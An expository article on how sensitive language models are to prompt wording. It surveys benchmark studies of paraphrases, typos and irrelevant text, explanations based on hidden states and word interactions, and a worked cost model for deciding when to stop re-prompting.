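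| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The correlations are averages over all pairs of templates for the same four open-weight models. For the last column, human raters checked Gemma 2's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark.

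Any scoring method that accepts correct answers in different forms seems to remove a good part of the apparent sensitivity, whether or not it uses a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues also scored answers with a rule-based program that recognises equivalent expressions, such as one half and 0.5. Rankings were as steady with that program as with the judge, at 0.96 for both.

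On GPQA, however, substantial prompt sensitivity remains. The rank correlation averaged 0.50. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers it only to 0.8, so the order often changed considerably. For 24 of the 50 questions, at least one template led to a different verdict from the rest. A single differing reply in twelve is enough for a question to count, and with only 50 questions, the true share with identical verdicts could plausibly lie between 38% and 66%. Human raters read these replies, so rigid scoring cannot explain the changes.

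A model used as a judge can also be sensitive to wording. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral 3.2 gave the same score to 90% of test items. With equivalent but reworded scoring instructions, it gave its most common score to only 50% to 73% of them. Mistral 3.2 was grading quality on a scale, which is harder than comparing a reply with a known answer. Hua and colleagues used a judge for the simpler task, and human raters largely agreed with it.

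Scoring probably inflates some of the losses in *Brittlebench* too. Its multiple-choice tests count an answer only if the model puts it inside a particular tag, and they do not use the option probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt contained worked examples and had quotation marks at both ends, whereas guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions. A model that merely misunderstood the questions should not do much worse than guessing, so many of Llama's replies must have lacked a readable answer.

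The GSM8K results raise the same suspicion. Llama 3.3 70B got only 54% of the unedited problems right in *Brittlebench*. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70% on a sample of the same benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B, an older model about a ninth of the size. The gap most likely comes from a difference in prompting or scoring.

The analysis of Claude's reasoning gives a rough idea of how much this matters for a stronger model. It left out every question for which the software could not extract an answer. On the remaining questions, Claude's accuracy without written reasoning was 92.0% before any edits, compared with 78.6% in the main results. The three edits lowered it by 2.8 points, compared with an average of 5.1 in the main results. Unreadable answers may account for part of that gap. Weighting may account for another part, because the main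 results count all six benchmarks equally, while the reasoning analysis pools the questions and so gives large benchmarks more influence.

Whether an unreadable answer is only an artefact depends on who or what reads it. An employee who gets "This complaint is highly urgent" in a chat window has her answer, but a program that accepts only the word "High" would leave the complaint unsorted. She would then need to fix the format, either by stating it more firmly in the prompt or by making the program more tolerant. Trying synonyms for "urgent" would waste her time. The strict test is right for HumanEval, because a program that refers to "numbe r" does not run even if its logic is sound. Word-level edits lowered Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval from 37% to under 1% because the model copied the broken words into its code.

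The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues tested clean rewordings and changes in answer format, and found that average accuracy hardly changed under tolerant scoring. Paraphrases also did little harm to most models in *Brittlebench*. The larger losses in that study came from typos, stray spaces and padding, which Hua and colleagues did not test.

### Synonyms and typos

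Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, report much larger losses from changes of vocabulary. They had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms throughout each test item. In a separate version, it kept the words but rearranged the sentences, for instance by turning active verbs into passive ones. Across 23 models, the synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points on average and the new sentence structures by 1.6. The gap was smaller on SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a Wikipedia passage. On a measure of overlap with the right answer, the synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points on average and the new sentence structures by 2.7.

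Many of the synonyms probably changed the task. In the example that Kostić and colleagues print, the question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The edited version changes the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The original terms are names of psychological theories, and a psychology student might well hesitate over the new versions.

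The contrast with *Brittlebench* supports this reading. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU in the synonym test, but 0.8 points on average over six benchmarks when *Brittlebench* changed the vocabulary of the questions. *Brittlebench* used GPT-4o to reword the questions, and about 98% of human ratings of its paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5.

All but the weakest models lost several points on MMLU, but the models' order hardly changed. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, was 0.98. This is also what one would expect if the synonyms made some questions harder, or impossible, for every model. Results on SQuAD and the clinical benchmark AMEGA were somewhat less stable, and GPT-4.1 nano fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD.

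Kostić and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust, since the larger ones lost more points on MMLU. But those models started from higher scores. GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points from a score of 86.1%, or 11% of its original score, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.0 points from 58.0%, or 12%. On SQuAD and AMEGA, the larger models tended to lose less.

The typo test by Zhu and colleagues is closer to ordinary typing than the one in *Brittlebench*. For their main results, they put one typo in each of 10% of the words, either replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent letters. They also added fillers such as "um" and "you know". The four benchmarks covered reading comprehension, everyday physics, story continuation and grade-school maths (GSM8K).

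| Model | No edits | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Fillers lengthened the prompt but made almost no difference to the open-weight models. A few typos caused a loss of 9 to 15 points, which is larger than any loss *Brittlebench* reports for Claude Opus 4.5 on multiple-choice questions, even though the typos in that benchmark were far denser.

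Some of these typos may have changed the task, which would explain part of the losses. Most of the failures on GSM8K involved damaged numbers, and a maths problem with a wrong digit can have a different right answer. *Brittlebench* kept its typos out of equations and mathematical expressions for that reason. This explanation is less likely for tasks without arithmetic. Qwen3.5 9B fell from 89% to 73% on the questions about everyday physics, where a reader could easily read past one wrong letter in every tenth word.

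It is also surprising that GPT-5.4 did worse with reasoning on. The gap between the two settings under wrong keys was 5.7 points, but Zhu and colleagues tested the commercial models on only 100 questions per benchmark, so the gap is about two standard errors if the runs are independent. This result and the small benefit that *Brittlebench* found for Claude give little reason to think that reasoning makes typos harmless, but the GPT-5.4 result is weak evidence that reasoning makes them worse.

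### Steady averages and changing answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrases usually shifted a model's accuracy by no more than 5 points and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers varied much more. On TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they varied substantially even where accuracy hardly changed. Stronger models and versions with reasoning were more consistently right or wrong on maths problems, though the numbers they gave still varied.

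Hua and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-mini got the same verdict under all twelve templates for 88% of the sampled SimpleQA questions. This figure may overstate the model's stability, because much of the agreement could come from questions it gets wrong every time, perhaps with a different wrong answer each time. SimpleQA is hard, and even the larger GPT-4.1 gets only about 30% of a revised version right.

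Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured the same thing with a proper correction for chance. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question without changing its wording. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and twice with each of ten different blocks of it, mostly with reasoning switched off. The researchers then estimated how much the results would have differed by chance and subtracted that.

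On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the extra text lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 2.1 points. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, the chance of a right answer fell by 26 points, and gains on other questions only partly offset this. GPT-5.5 was the least affected of the models without reasoning. Its average rose by 0.3 points, and the chance of a right answer on its worst tenth of questions fell by 10 points. Mistral Large 3 was the most affected, with a drop of 53 points on the worst tenth of questions from GPQA Diamond.

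Few people paste gibberish into a prompt, but irrelevant text is common enough. The employee might copy a whole email thread when only the last message contains the complaint. Zhang and colleagues found that random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions also made GPT-5.4's answers unstable.

They could not predict which questions would change. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. Questions that a model already answered inconsistently tended to change more, but in either direction. The changes in one model were unrelated to those in another, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. A list of complaints that cause errors in one model would therefore be of little use for checking its replacement.

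### Newer models against older ones

These results give no evidence that each generation of models is less sensitive to the prompt than the last. The table compares related models within the same test. All figures are losses in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Models, older and newer | Test | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini | Synonyms on MMLU (Kostić and colleagues) | 8.3 | 9.3 |
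| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini | Sentence structure on MMLU (Kostić and colleagues) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 without reasoning | Wrong keys (Zhu and colleagues) | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 without reasoning | Swapped letters (Zhu and colleagues) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | Worst padding (*Brittlebench*) | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 | Irrelevant text, worst tenth of MMLU-Pro (Zhang and colleagues) | 19.7 | 26.2 |
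| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Irrelevant text, worst tenth of MMLU-Pro (Zhang and colleagues) | 26.2 | 10.0 |

The differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are small enough that they could be due to chance. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is large. It also appears on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but not on SimpleQA, where GPT-5.5's worst tenth lost 11.0 points and GPT-5.4's lost 7.4. Sclar and colleagues' maximum of 76 points can't be used to measure the improvement since older models such as LLaMA-2, because they used rigid scoring methods and 76 is a maximum over 53 tasks, while the figures above are averages over six benchmarks.

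Results on models from the second half of 2026 mostly come from side checks in papers on other topics. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent an alien creature and scores how far it departs from familiar life. In an appendix, it tests six wordings of the request, with ten replies to each. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97, the largest change from the original wording's score among the models tested. The highest score came from a wording that asked what the creature looks like and how it lives. A wording that said the creature had evolved on its planet scored 7.67. Both may call for a different kind of answer. A version that asked the model to "envision" a creature on "an alien world" scored 5.27, almost the same as the original.

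*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It asks models what they would protect first, for example a healthy dog in a raincoat or an unframed watercolour when it starts to rain on both. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 such prompts, and 262 of the new versions passed a check by two judges. Four models answered each one four times, and no model's choices changed by a statistically reliable amount. The judges rejected any rewording that seemed to alter the dilemma, so this is a good test of prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, but people who reword their own prompts have no such check and may also change the meaning.

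## Why a change of wording changes the answer

A rewording can change the answer because of the model or because of the request. A model may process two equivalent prompts differently even when both make clear what the user wants. Or the prompt may leave several good answers open, so that a small change in wording determines which one the model gives. The employee sorting complaints can fix only the second problem herself, by making her request clearer.

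### How a rewording travels through the model

Liu and Chu treat a language model as a mathematical function. Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer transforms. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position in the prompt. Two paraphrases produce two hidden states there, $h_0$ and $h_1$. Liu and Chu aim to work out how far the difference between them can change the log-probability of a particular next token $y$, such as the letter of the correct option.

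For a function of one variable, the value at a nearby point is roughly the old value plus the slope times the distance moved. A hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the single slope becomes a gradient, which is a list with one slope for each number. Expanding the function to first order around the first prompt gives

$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1-h_0)$$

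The right-hand side multiplies each slope by the change in the matching number and adds up the products. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of such a sum cannot exceed the length of one list times the length of the other, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. To first order, therefore,

$$\left|\Delta\log\pi(y\mid h)\right|\le\left\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\right\|\cdot\left\|h_1-h_0\right\|$$

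A paraphrase must have little effect if the slopes are small enough or the two hidden states are close enough together. But large slopes and distant hidden states don't guarantee a large effect, because the effects of changing different numbers in the hidden state can offset each other. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with slopes of 0.3 and −0.4, and a paraphrase raised the numbers by 2 and 1. The estimated change would be 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, while the bound (the length of the slope vector times the distance between the hidden states) would be 0.5 × 2.24, or 1.12.

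Liu and Chu calculated both factors for 11 small models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The slopes shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising, and it also rose in the other ten models. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, most layers moved pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them.

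That comparison is less reliable than it looks because the distances are on different scales. For the image classifier, every list was scaled to a length of 1 before measuring, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. Hidden states in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, so two of them can move apart while pointing in nearly the same direction. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) also found more stability than the word "disperse" suggests. It modelled how the hidden states change when one question about a text replaces another. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a transformation fitted to a paraphrase of the new question also predicted the hidden states for the original wording, on new texts and in most layers.

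Liu and Chu's best evidence comes from an intervention in which they ran one prompt, swapped in the hidden state of its paraphrase partway through, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. On Qwen1.5 4B, the average gap in log-probability without a swap was 2.49, so one prompt typically made the right answer about 12 times as likely as the other did. Swapping a quarter of the way through reduced the gap to 1.66, swapping halfway through reduced it to 1.06, and swapping three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about two. The difference between the answers therefore passes through these hidden states. But a later swap leaves fewer layers in which the two calculations can diverge, so we would expect some reduction whether or not models disperse equivalent prompts.

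In most of the tests, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by formatting slips such as extra spaces and stray capitals, then synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to the tokenizer, since a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces while a synonym leaves most of the tokens unchanged. This fits the benchmark results, in which typos usually lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did. Their main text and an appendix contradict each other on whether replaced words or misaligned tokens move the states more.

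They also report that models with a lower average bound have a lower PromptSensiScore. This correlation holds only within a model series, and each series has just two or three models. A straight line always fits two points, so the result adds little.

A counting task shows that a model can have the right number partway through its computation and still give a wrong answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on five wordings of one counting instruction, for which the right answer was 10. The model answered 10 to two of them, 8 to another two, and 14 to the original. Its hidden state entering layer 26 most favoured 10 under both the original wording and a "how many" version, but the model then answered 14 to the original and 10 to the other. The paper found no single mechanism that explained the results for all five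 wordings.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) argues that components representing the task explain why a model's behaviour varies with the prompt. In the paper's main test model, these components produce signals that translate into words describing the task, such as "cities" when the prompt asks for the capital of Japan. Different styles of prompt share these components.

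### Interactions between words

Qin and colleagues break a model's answer down into contributions from combinations of words. In the dishwasher complaint, "shut" and "off" mean little separately, but together they suggest that the damage has stopped. An interaction is the effect that a set of words has jointly, beyond the effects of its smaller parts. To measure it, the researchers mask words in the input and record $v$, the log-odds that the model gives to the right answer. For a set of words $S$, the interaction is

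$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(x_{S'})$$

where $x_{S'}$ is the input with only the words in $S'$ left visible. For two words, this is $v$ with both visible, minus $v$ with each one alone, plus $v$ with neither. Suppose the log-odds of "Medium" are 0.5 with both "shut" and "off" visible, −0.9 with only "shut", −0.8 with only "off", and −1 with neither. The interaction is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 1, or 1.2.

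All the interactions together add up exactly to the model's score. That is an algebraic identity, true of any function of the words, so it doesn't show that a model works in these units. The empirical support comes from the finding that only a few interactions matter. A sentence of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible combinations, and the strongest 3% to 5% reproduced the models' scores closely. (Qin and colleagues also count "or" interactions, which take effect when at least one of the words is visible.)

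They then compared the interactions under five templates that differed only in details such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". One question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. Capitalizing the heading above the options changed the model's answer from dogs, which is right, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which the question depended on, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

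Their measure of instability takes each strong interaction under two templates, $I$ and $\hat I$, and calculates

$$\frac{|I-\hat I|}{(|I|+|\hat I|)/2}$$

The result is 0 if the interaction is unchanged, 0.67 if it doubles and 2 if it changes sign. In the egg question, the pair of words scores 0.03 and the group of four scores 2. Averaged over interactions, questions and pairs of templates, the scores of 50 open-weight models ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B v0.3. Even a score of 1.27 is what a model would get if every strong interaction changed more than fourfold.

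Models often gave the same answer under every template, but most of the strong interactions were unstable even then. Qin and colleagues see this as hidden unreliability, though many of the changes may cancel out and have no practical consequence. The masking may also add instability, because it replaces words with special tokens that rarely appear in ordinary text. Still, models with higher scores gave less consistent answers, so the measure captures something relevant to users.

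Four factors were associated with lower scores. One was a dense architecture, which uses all of the model's parameters for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks.

| Factor | Comparison | Proposed reason | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Chat models and the base models behind them | Training on instructions teaches the model what a template is for | Correlation, though each pair has a base model in common |
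| Scale | Smaller and larger models in one series | Larger models encode more stable interactions | Correlation |
| Dense architecture | Dense and mixture-of-experts models, mostly within a family | A small edit may send the text to different experts | Correlation, which also holds at similar active size |
| Examples in the prompt | The same models with zero to three examples | One example is enough to establish the task | Experiment |

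The three correlations compare released models, which can differ in training data and many other ways. The researchers controlled only the examples, and only the templates with examples included an instruction to choose the single best answer and give just its letter. Instability fell most between zero examples and one, so the instruction may explain part of that drop. Later examples, which came without any new instruction, reduced instability less.

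All four factors mainly stabilised interactions between only a few words, which were already the most stable. Interactions involving more than two thirds of the words stayed about as unstable as before. A plausible reason is that pairs such as "lay eggs" appear very often in training text, while a particular combination of eight words may never appear.

### Words and phrases in stable prompts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for wordings associated with stable results. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as programming, creative writing and maths, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times, making 132,000 prompts including the originals. The rewrites changed the sentence structure, style or spelling, added irrelevant background, or made the request vaguer. Qwen-Plus answered the prompts, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to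 100.

Instructions with a higher average score had a smaller spread across their 11 versions. A straight line through the results explains 70% of the variance, and Xie and colleagues call this a "scaling law". It is a correlation, and part of it follows from how averages and standard deviations are calculated. If all 11 answers score 90, the standard deviation is 0. If one drops to 30, the average falls to 84.5 and the standard deviation rises to about 17. Any cause of occasional bad answers would produce the same pattern.

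They also compared the wording of the 3,247 instructions that scored well and varied little with that of the rest. Technical terms such as "algorithm" and "protocol" were more common in the stable group, as were explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". This too is a correlation. Prompts that contain "algorithm" tend to ask for different things from prompts that don't, and some tasks may be easier to answer and score consistently.

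A follow-up experiment tested this by rewriting prompts to include such phrases, using 2,000 samples for each of six types of task. For programming, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average rose from 77 to 83. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the average also fell, from 79 to 73.

These rewrites changed the request as well as the phrasing. In Xie and colleagues' example, the original prompt is for a Python function that sorts a list, and the rewrite specifies a particular sorting method, QuickSort. The original allowed any method, so many different programs would have been correct. Much of the gain in stability probably came from making the request more specific.

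### When a request allows several good answers

An underspecified prompt, such as the employee's original instruction, magnifies the model's existing sensitivity. Suppose only "High" and "Medium" are possible for the leaking dishwasher, and a paraphrase shifts the gap between their scores by 1 towards "Medium". If "High" was ahead by 0.4, its probability drops from 0.60 to 0.35 and "Medium" becomes the most likely label. If a clear definition had put "High" ahead by 4, its probability would drop only from 0.98 to 0.95. The first-order expansion shows the same effect. At a temperature of 1, the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, which is 0.4 when $p$ is 0.6 and 0.02 when $p$ is 0.98.

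*What Prompts Don't Say* tested how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. It used 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task. In 41% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 71% for format requirements and 23% for requirements that apply only in certain situations. For example, a travel assistant may open with a summary without being asked but fail to warn about the weather.

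Models meet a requirement less consistently when they do so by default than when the prompt states it. After controlling for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation across prompts in how often models met a requirement was 7.9 points when it was unstated and 0.8 when it was stated. These prompts differed in which other requirements they contained, not just in phrasing. An employee who adds a rule about tone could therefore lose a useful, unrelated default behavior.

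Some of the sensitivity in published tests may come from underspecified prompts. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts, which contained no instructions, with ten that stated the task and the possible labels. They tested three older Llama models, each in a base and a fine-tuned version. On MMLU, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.6% with the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across wordings. With instructions, it averaged 57.0%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.6 points.

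The minimal prompts often gave every label a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, so a scoring program that picks the most likely label is comparing tiny numbers that may mean very little. Several of Liu and Chu's templates have a similar weakness. They end after the last option without asking for a letter, so a letter is only one of many reasonable ways to begin the reply. That omission may explain some of the differences Liu and Chu measured.

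Instructions did not always help. When the base version of Llama 3.2 3B classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding instructions lowered its average score from 82.6% to 77.6% and raised the standard deviation from 5.1 to 11.9. Worked examples helped most consistently. Adding two examples per label to minimal prompts raised the fine-tuned Llama 3.1's average score on MMLU from 51.2% to 66.7% and reduced the standard deviation from 20.7 to 2.4.

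Pecher and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the correct label from the hidden states at each layer. In most cases it was accurate in the middle layers under both kinds of prompt, then became less accurate towards the final layers. This suggests that a vague prompt affects how the model represents the material less than it affects how the model turns that representation into an answer. The evidence is indirect, since a classifier may pick up information that the model never uses.

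Underspecification can't explain everything, however. Typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in tests by Zhu and colleagues, and many of the affected questions must still have been clear to a human reader, so at least part of that loss comes from the model.

### Edits that models should not ignore

Low sensitivity to wording is desirable only when an edit leaves the task unchanged. Ismailov and Asanova took 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site for job interviews, and edited each one in up to ten successive steps. One series of edits deleted progressively more text, another swapped single words that change the task, such as "max" for "min", and a third replaced ordinary nouns with obscure technical terms. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 11,853 programs, which the researchers ran against the tests for the original problems. If an edit changed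 the task, a program that still passed those tests had usually solved the original problem instead of the edited one.

| Edit | Programs that still passed the original tests |
|---|---|
| Deleting most of the problem | 85% |
| Swapping a word that changes the task | 46% |
| Replacing ordinary words with jargon | 56% |

The models failed 8% to 15% of the problems even without edits, so the deletions had almost no effect. Ismailov and Asanova say the final prompts had lost 90% of their text, but also that each step removed 10% of the *remaining* tokens, which would leave about a third of the text after ten steps. Either way, the models were relying heavily on information that wasn't in the shortened prompts.

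One clue to the task was the name of the required function. A name such as "countSegments" nearly reveals the task. When the researchers replaced these names with a neutral word, the pass rate after the heaviest deletions fell to 65%, and the rate after task-changing swaps fell from 46% to 34%. The original names had helped the models cope with missing text, but had also led them to keep solving the old problem after the task changed.

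The 54% of programs that failed after a task-changing swap did not necessarily solve the new problem. Some may have been wrong, and nobody wrote new tests to check. Some swaps, however, may have left the original solution valid. The jargon results are even harder to interpret. One problem defined a segment as an unbroken run of "non-space characters", and the edit changed "characters" to "phonemes", which are units of speech sound. The models still split the text at spaces, but a human programmer might well have done the same, assuming the word was a mistake.

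Models that reasoned before answering were no better at noticing the changes. They passed the original tests 4 points more often than the other models after the jargon edits, and about as often after the swaps that changed the task.

Familiarity is a likely explanation, since solutions to LeetCode problems are widely available online. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that the best of 11 models solved well-known logic puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse on altered versions. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote maths problems so that models had to find a different quantity, and they sometimes gave the answer to the original problem. In one case, a model correctly derived −1, rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative, and then used a nonsensical calculation to get 20, the original answer. Models gave the original answer less often on newer benchmarks, which they are less likely to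 have seen in training.

If an office rates complaints from 1 to 5, with 5 the most urgent, a model might follow the more common convention that 1 is the most urgent. Its labels could then be identical under every paraphrase of the prompt and still be reversed. A test of prompt sensitivity should therefore include a few edits that ought to change the answer.

### Telling the causes apart

The employee can distinguish the two causes by asking whether a competent person, given only the prompt, could tell what was wanted. If not, the prompt is missing information, which she should add before she tries synonyms. If a person could tell, and the labels still change with the wording by more than run-to-run variation would explain, the cause is in the model.

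The employee's original instruction fails this test, but a stranger could label the dishwasher complaint after reading the definition about damage happening now. Misspelling "urgency" as "urgancy" wouldn't change the stranger's label, so if it changes the model's label, the problem is probably in the model.

Researchers already use versions of this test. For *Brittlebench*, three experts checked samples of edited questions to see whether each edit had changed or removed anything needed to reach the same answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models' labels with those of three human coders. Several models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, changed their labels across prompts more often on texts where the human coders also disagreed. The strength and even the direction of this link varied by model. Zhang and colleagues found no such link when they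 added irrelevant text to prompts, so ambiguity probably accounts for only some kinds of instability.

The person taking the test should have only the text the model is given. A colleague who has worked at the shop for years will fill gaps in the prompt from memory and find it clear. It is better to have two people from outside the department use the prompt to label the same ten complaints separately, then compare their labels. If they label a complaint differently, either the prompt or the complaint is ambiguous.

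Wording affects people's answers too, so people are an imperfect standard of comparison. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites decades of survey research in which equivalent questions drew different answers. In its own test on a language model, rearranging the clauses of a prompt gave results that differed from those of the other wordings by 8 to 28 percentage points, while using synonyms made a difference of only 3 points, which could be chance. To find out whether people are as sensitive to a rearranged prompt, the employee can give each of her two outsiders a different version.

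## What trial and error costs the user

Suppose the employee asks a chat tool to write a reply to the customer with the leaking dishwasher. The draft promises a refund, but the shop always sends a repairer first. She can add that rule to the prompt, reword it, send the same prompt again, or write the reply herself, which would take about 20 minutes.

On each attempt, she writes a prompt, waits for the output and checks it. If the output isn't good enough, she works out what went wrong, then revises the prompt or gives up. Changing a phrase takes seconds, but she has to read the whole next draft because it may get the repairer right and the delivery date wrong.

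With some tools, waiting and checking take so long that people stop revising. In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) observed 24 people using Marble, a commercial tool that builds a 3D world from a written description. Participants had to wait for each new version and then walk through the world to check it. They found it easy to ask for a theme or mood but hard to describe layout and scale. Pyae attributes their trouble refining the worlds to slow generation, unclear feedback and hard-to-find controls rather than a lack of skill. The study had no faster version for comparison, so it is unclear how much each of these factors mattered.

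Checking takes even longer for a template, where every revision means rechecking a batch of labels. Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, give each step its own cost. In one of their models, a user sends a query and checks $A$ results, then gives $F$ rounds of feedback and checks another $A$ results after each. If a query costs $C_q$, a round of feedback $C_f$ and a single check $C_a$, the total is

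$$C_q + F\,C_f + (1+F)\,A\,C_a$$

Suppose the employee spends three minutes writing her complaint template and one minute on each of four revisions. If she checks ten labels for each of the five versions, at half a minute per label, the total is 3 + 4 + 25, or 32 minutes. Revising twice as fast would save her two minutes. Checking five labels per version instead of ten would save 12.5, but she would miss more errors. Azzopardi and colleagues did not fit their model to data, so these numbers are only an illustration.

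### When another try is worth it

A simpler model gives the employee a rule for when to stop. Suppose each try takes $c$ minutes, including waiting and checking, and produces an acceptable letter with probability $p$. After a failure she is back where she started, so her expected total time $E$ satisfies

$$E = c + (1-p)E$$

and therefore $E = c/p$. At two minutes a try and an even chance of success, she can expect to spend four minutes. If the letter takes $M$ minutes by hand, prompting is cheaper as long as $c/p$ is less than $M$. With $c = 2$ and $M = 20$, that is true whenever $p$ is above 0.1.

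If she knew $p$, a failure would not change this calculation, and she should never stop once she had started. In practice she doesn't know it, and each failure is a reason to lower her estimate. Suppose she begins with a uniform prior, meaning that she considers every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of $k$ failures in a row is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

and the probability of $k$ failures followed by a success is

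$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

The ratio of these two probabilities is the chance that the next try succeeds after $k$ failures, which comes to $1/(k+2)$. Another try costs her $c$ minutes and has that chance of saving her $M$ minutes of writing, so it pays while

$$\frac{M}{k+2} > c$$

| Failures so far | Chance that the next try works | Expected saving | Cost of the try |
|---|---|---|---|
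| 0 | 50% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 33% | 6.7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 25% | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 17% | 3.3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 10% | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

After eight failures, another try would take her as much time as it is expected to save. The chance of success falls with each further failure, so she should then write the letter herself. If she follows this rule, she will make 2.7 tries and take 7.7 minutes on average, including the times when she ends up writing by hand. But all eight tries will fail one time in nine, and the letter will then take her 36 minutes, 16 of them on prompts. She can't recover those 16 minutes, so they are no reason to keep trying.

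The limit of eight failures depends heavily on the uniform prior. Suppose instead that the model can write nine letters in ten, with an 80% chance of success on each try, and can never write the tenth because it needs a delivery record the model does not have. After one failure, the next try has a 51% chance of working. After two, the chance is 21%, and after three it is 5%, which is below the 10% she needs. She should give up after three failures instead of eight.

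The rule also depends on how long the task takes by hand. Prompting would rarely save time on a single urgency label, because checking the label takes about as long as choosing it by hand.

### Resending, rewording and adding information

So far every try has had the same chance of success, whatever the wording. Suppose instead that half of all equivalent wordings succeed 90% of the time and the other half 30%, and the employee can't tell which are which. If her first try fails, there is an 87.5% chance that she picked a bad wording. Sending the same prompt again would then work 37.5% of the time, while a new wording picked at random would work 60% of the time.

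If she resends the same wording until it works, she will need 2.2 tries on average, compared with 1.7 if she changes the wording after every failure. At two minutes a try, resending takes her an extra 1.1 minutes per letter. If every wording had a 60% chance of working, resending would work just as well and save her the trouble of rewriting.

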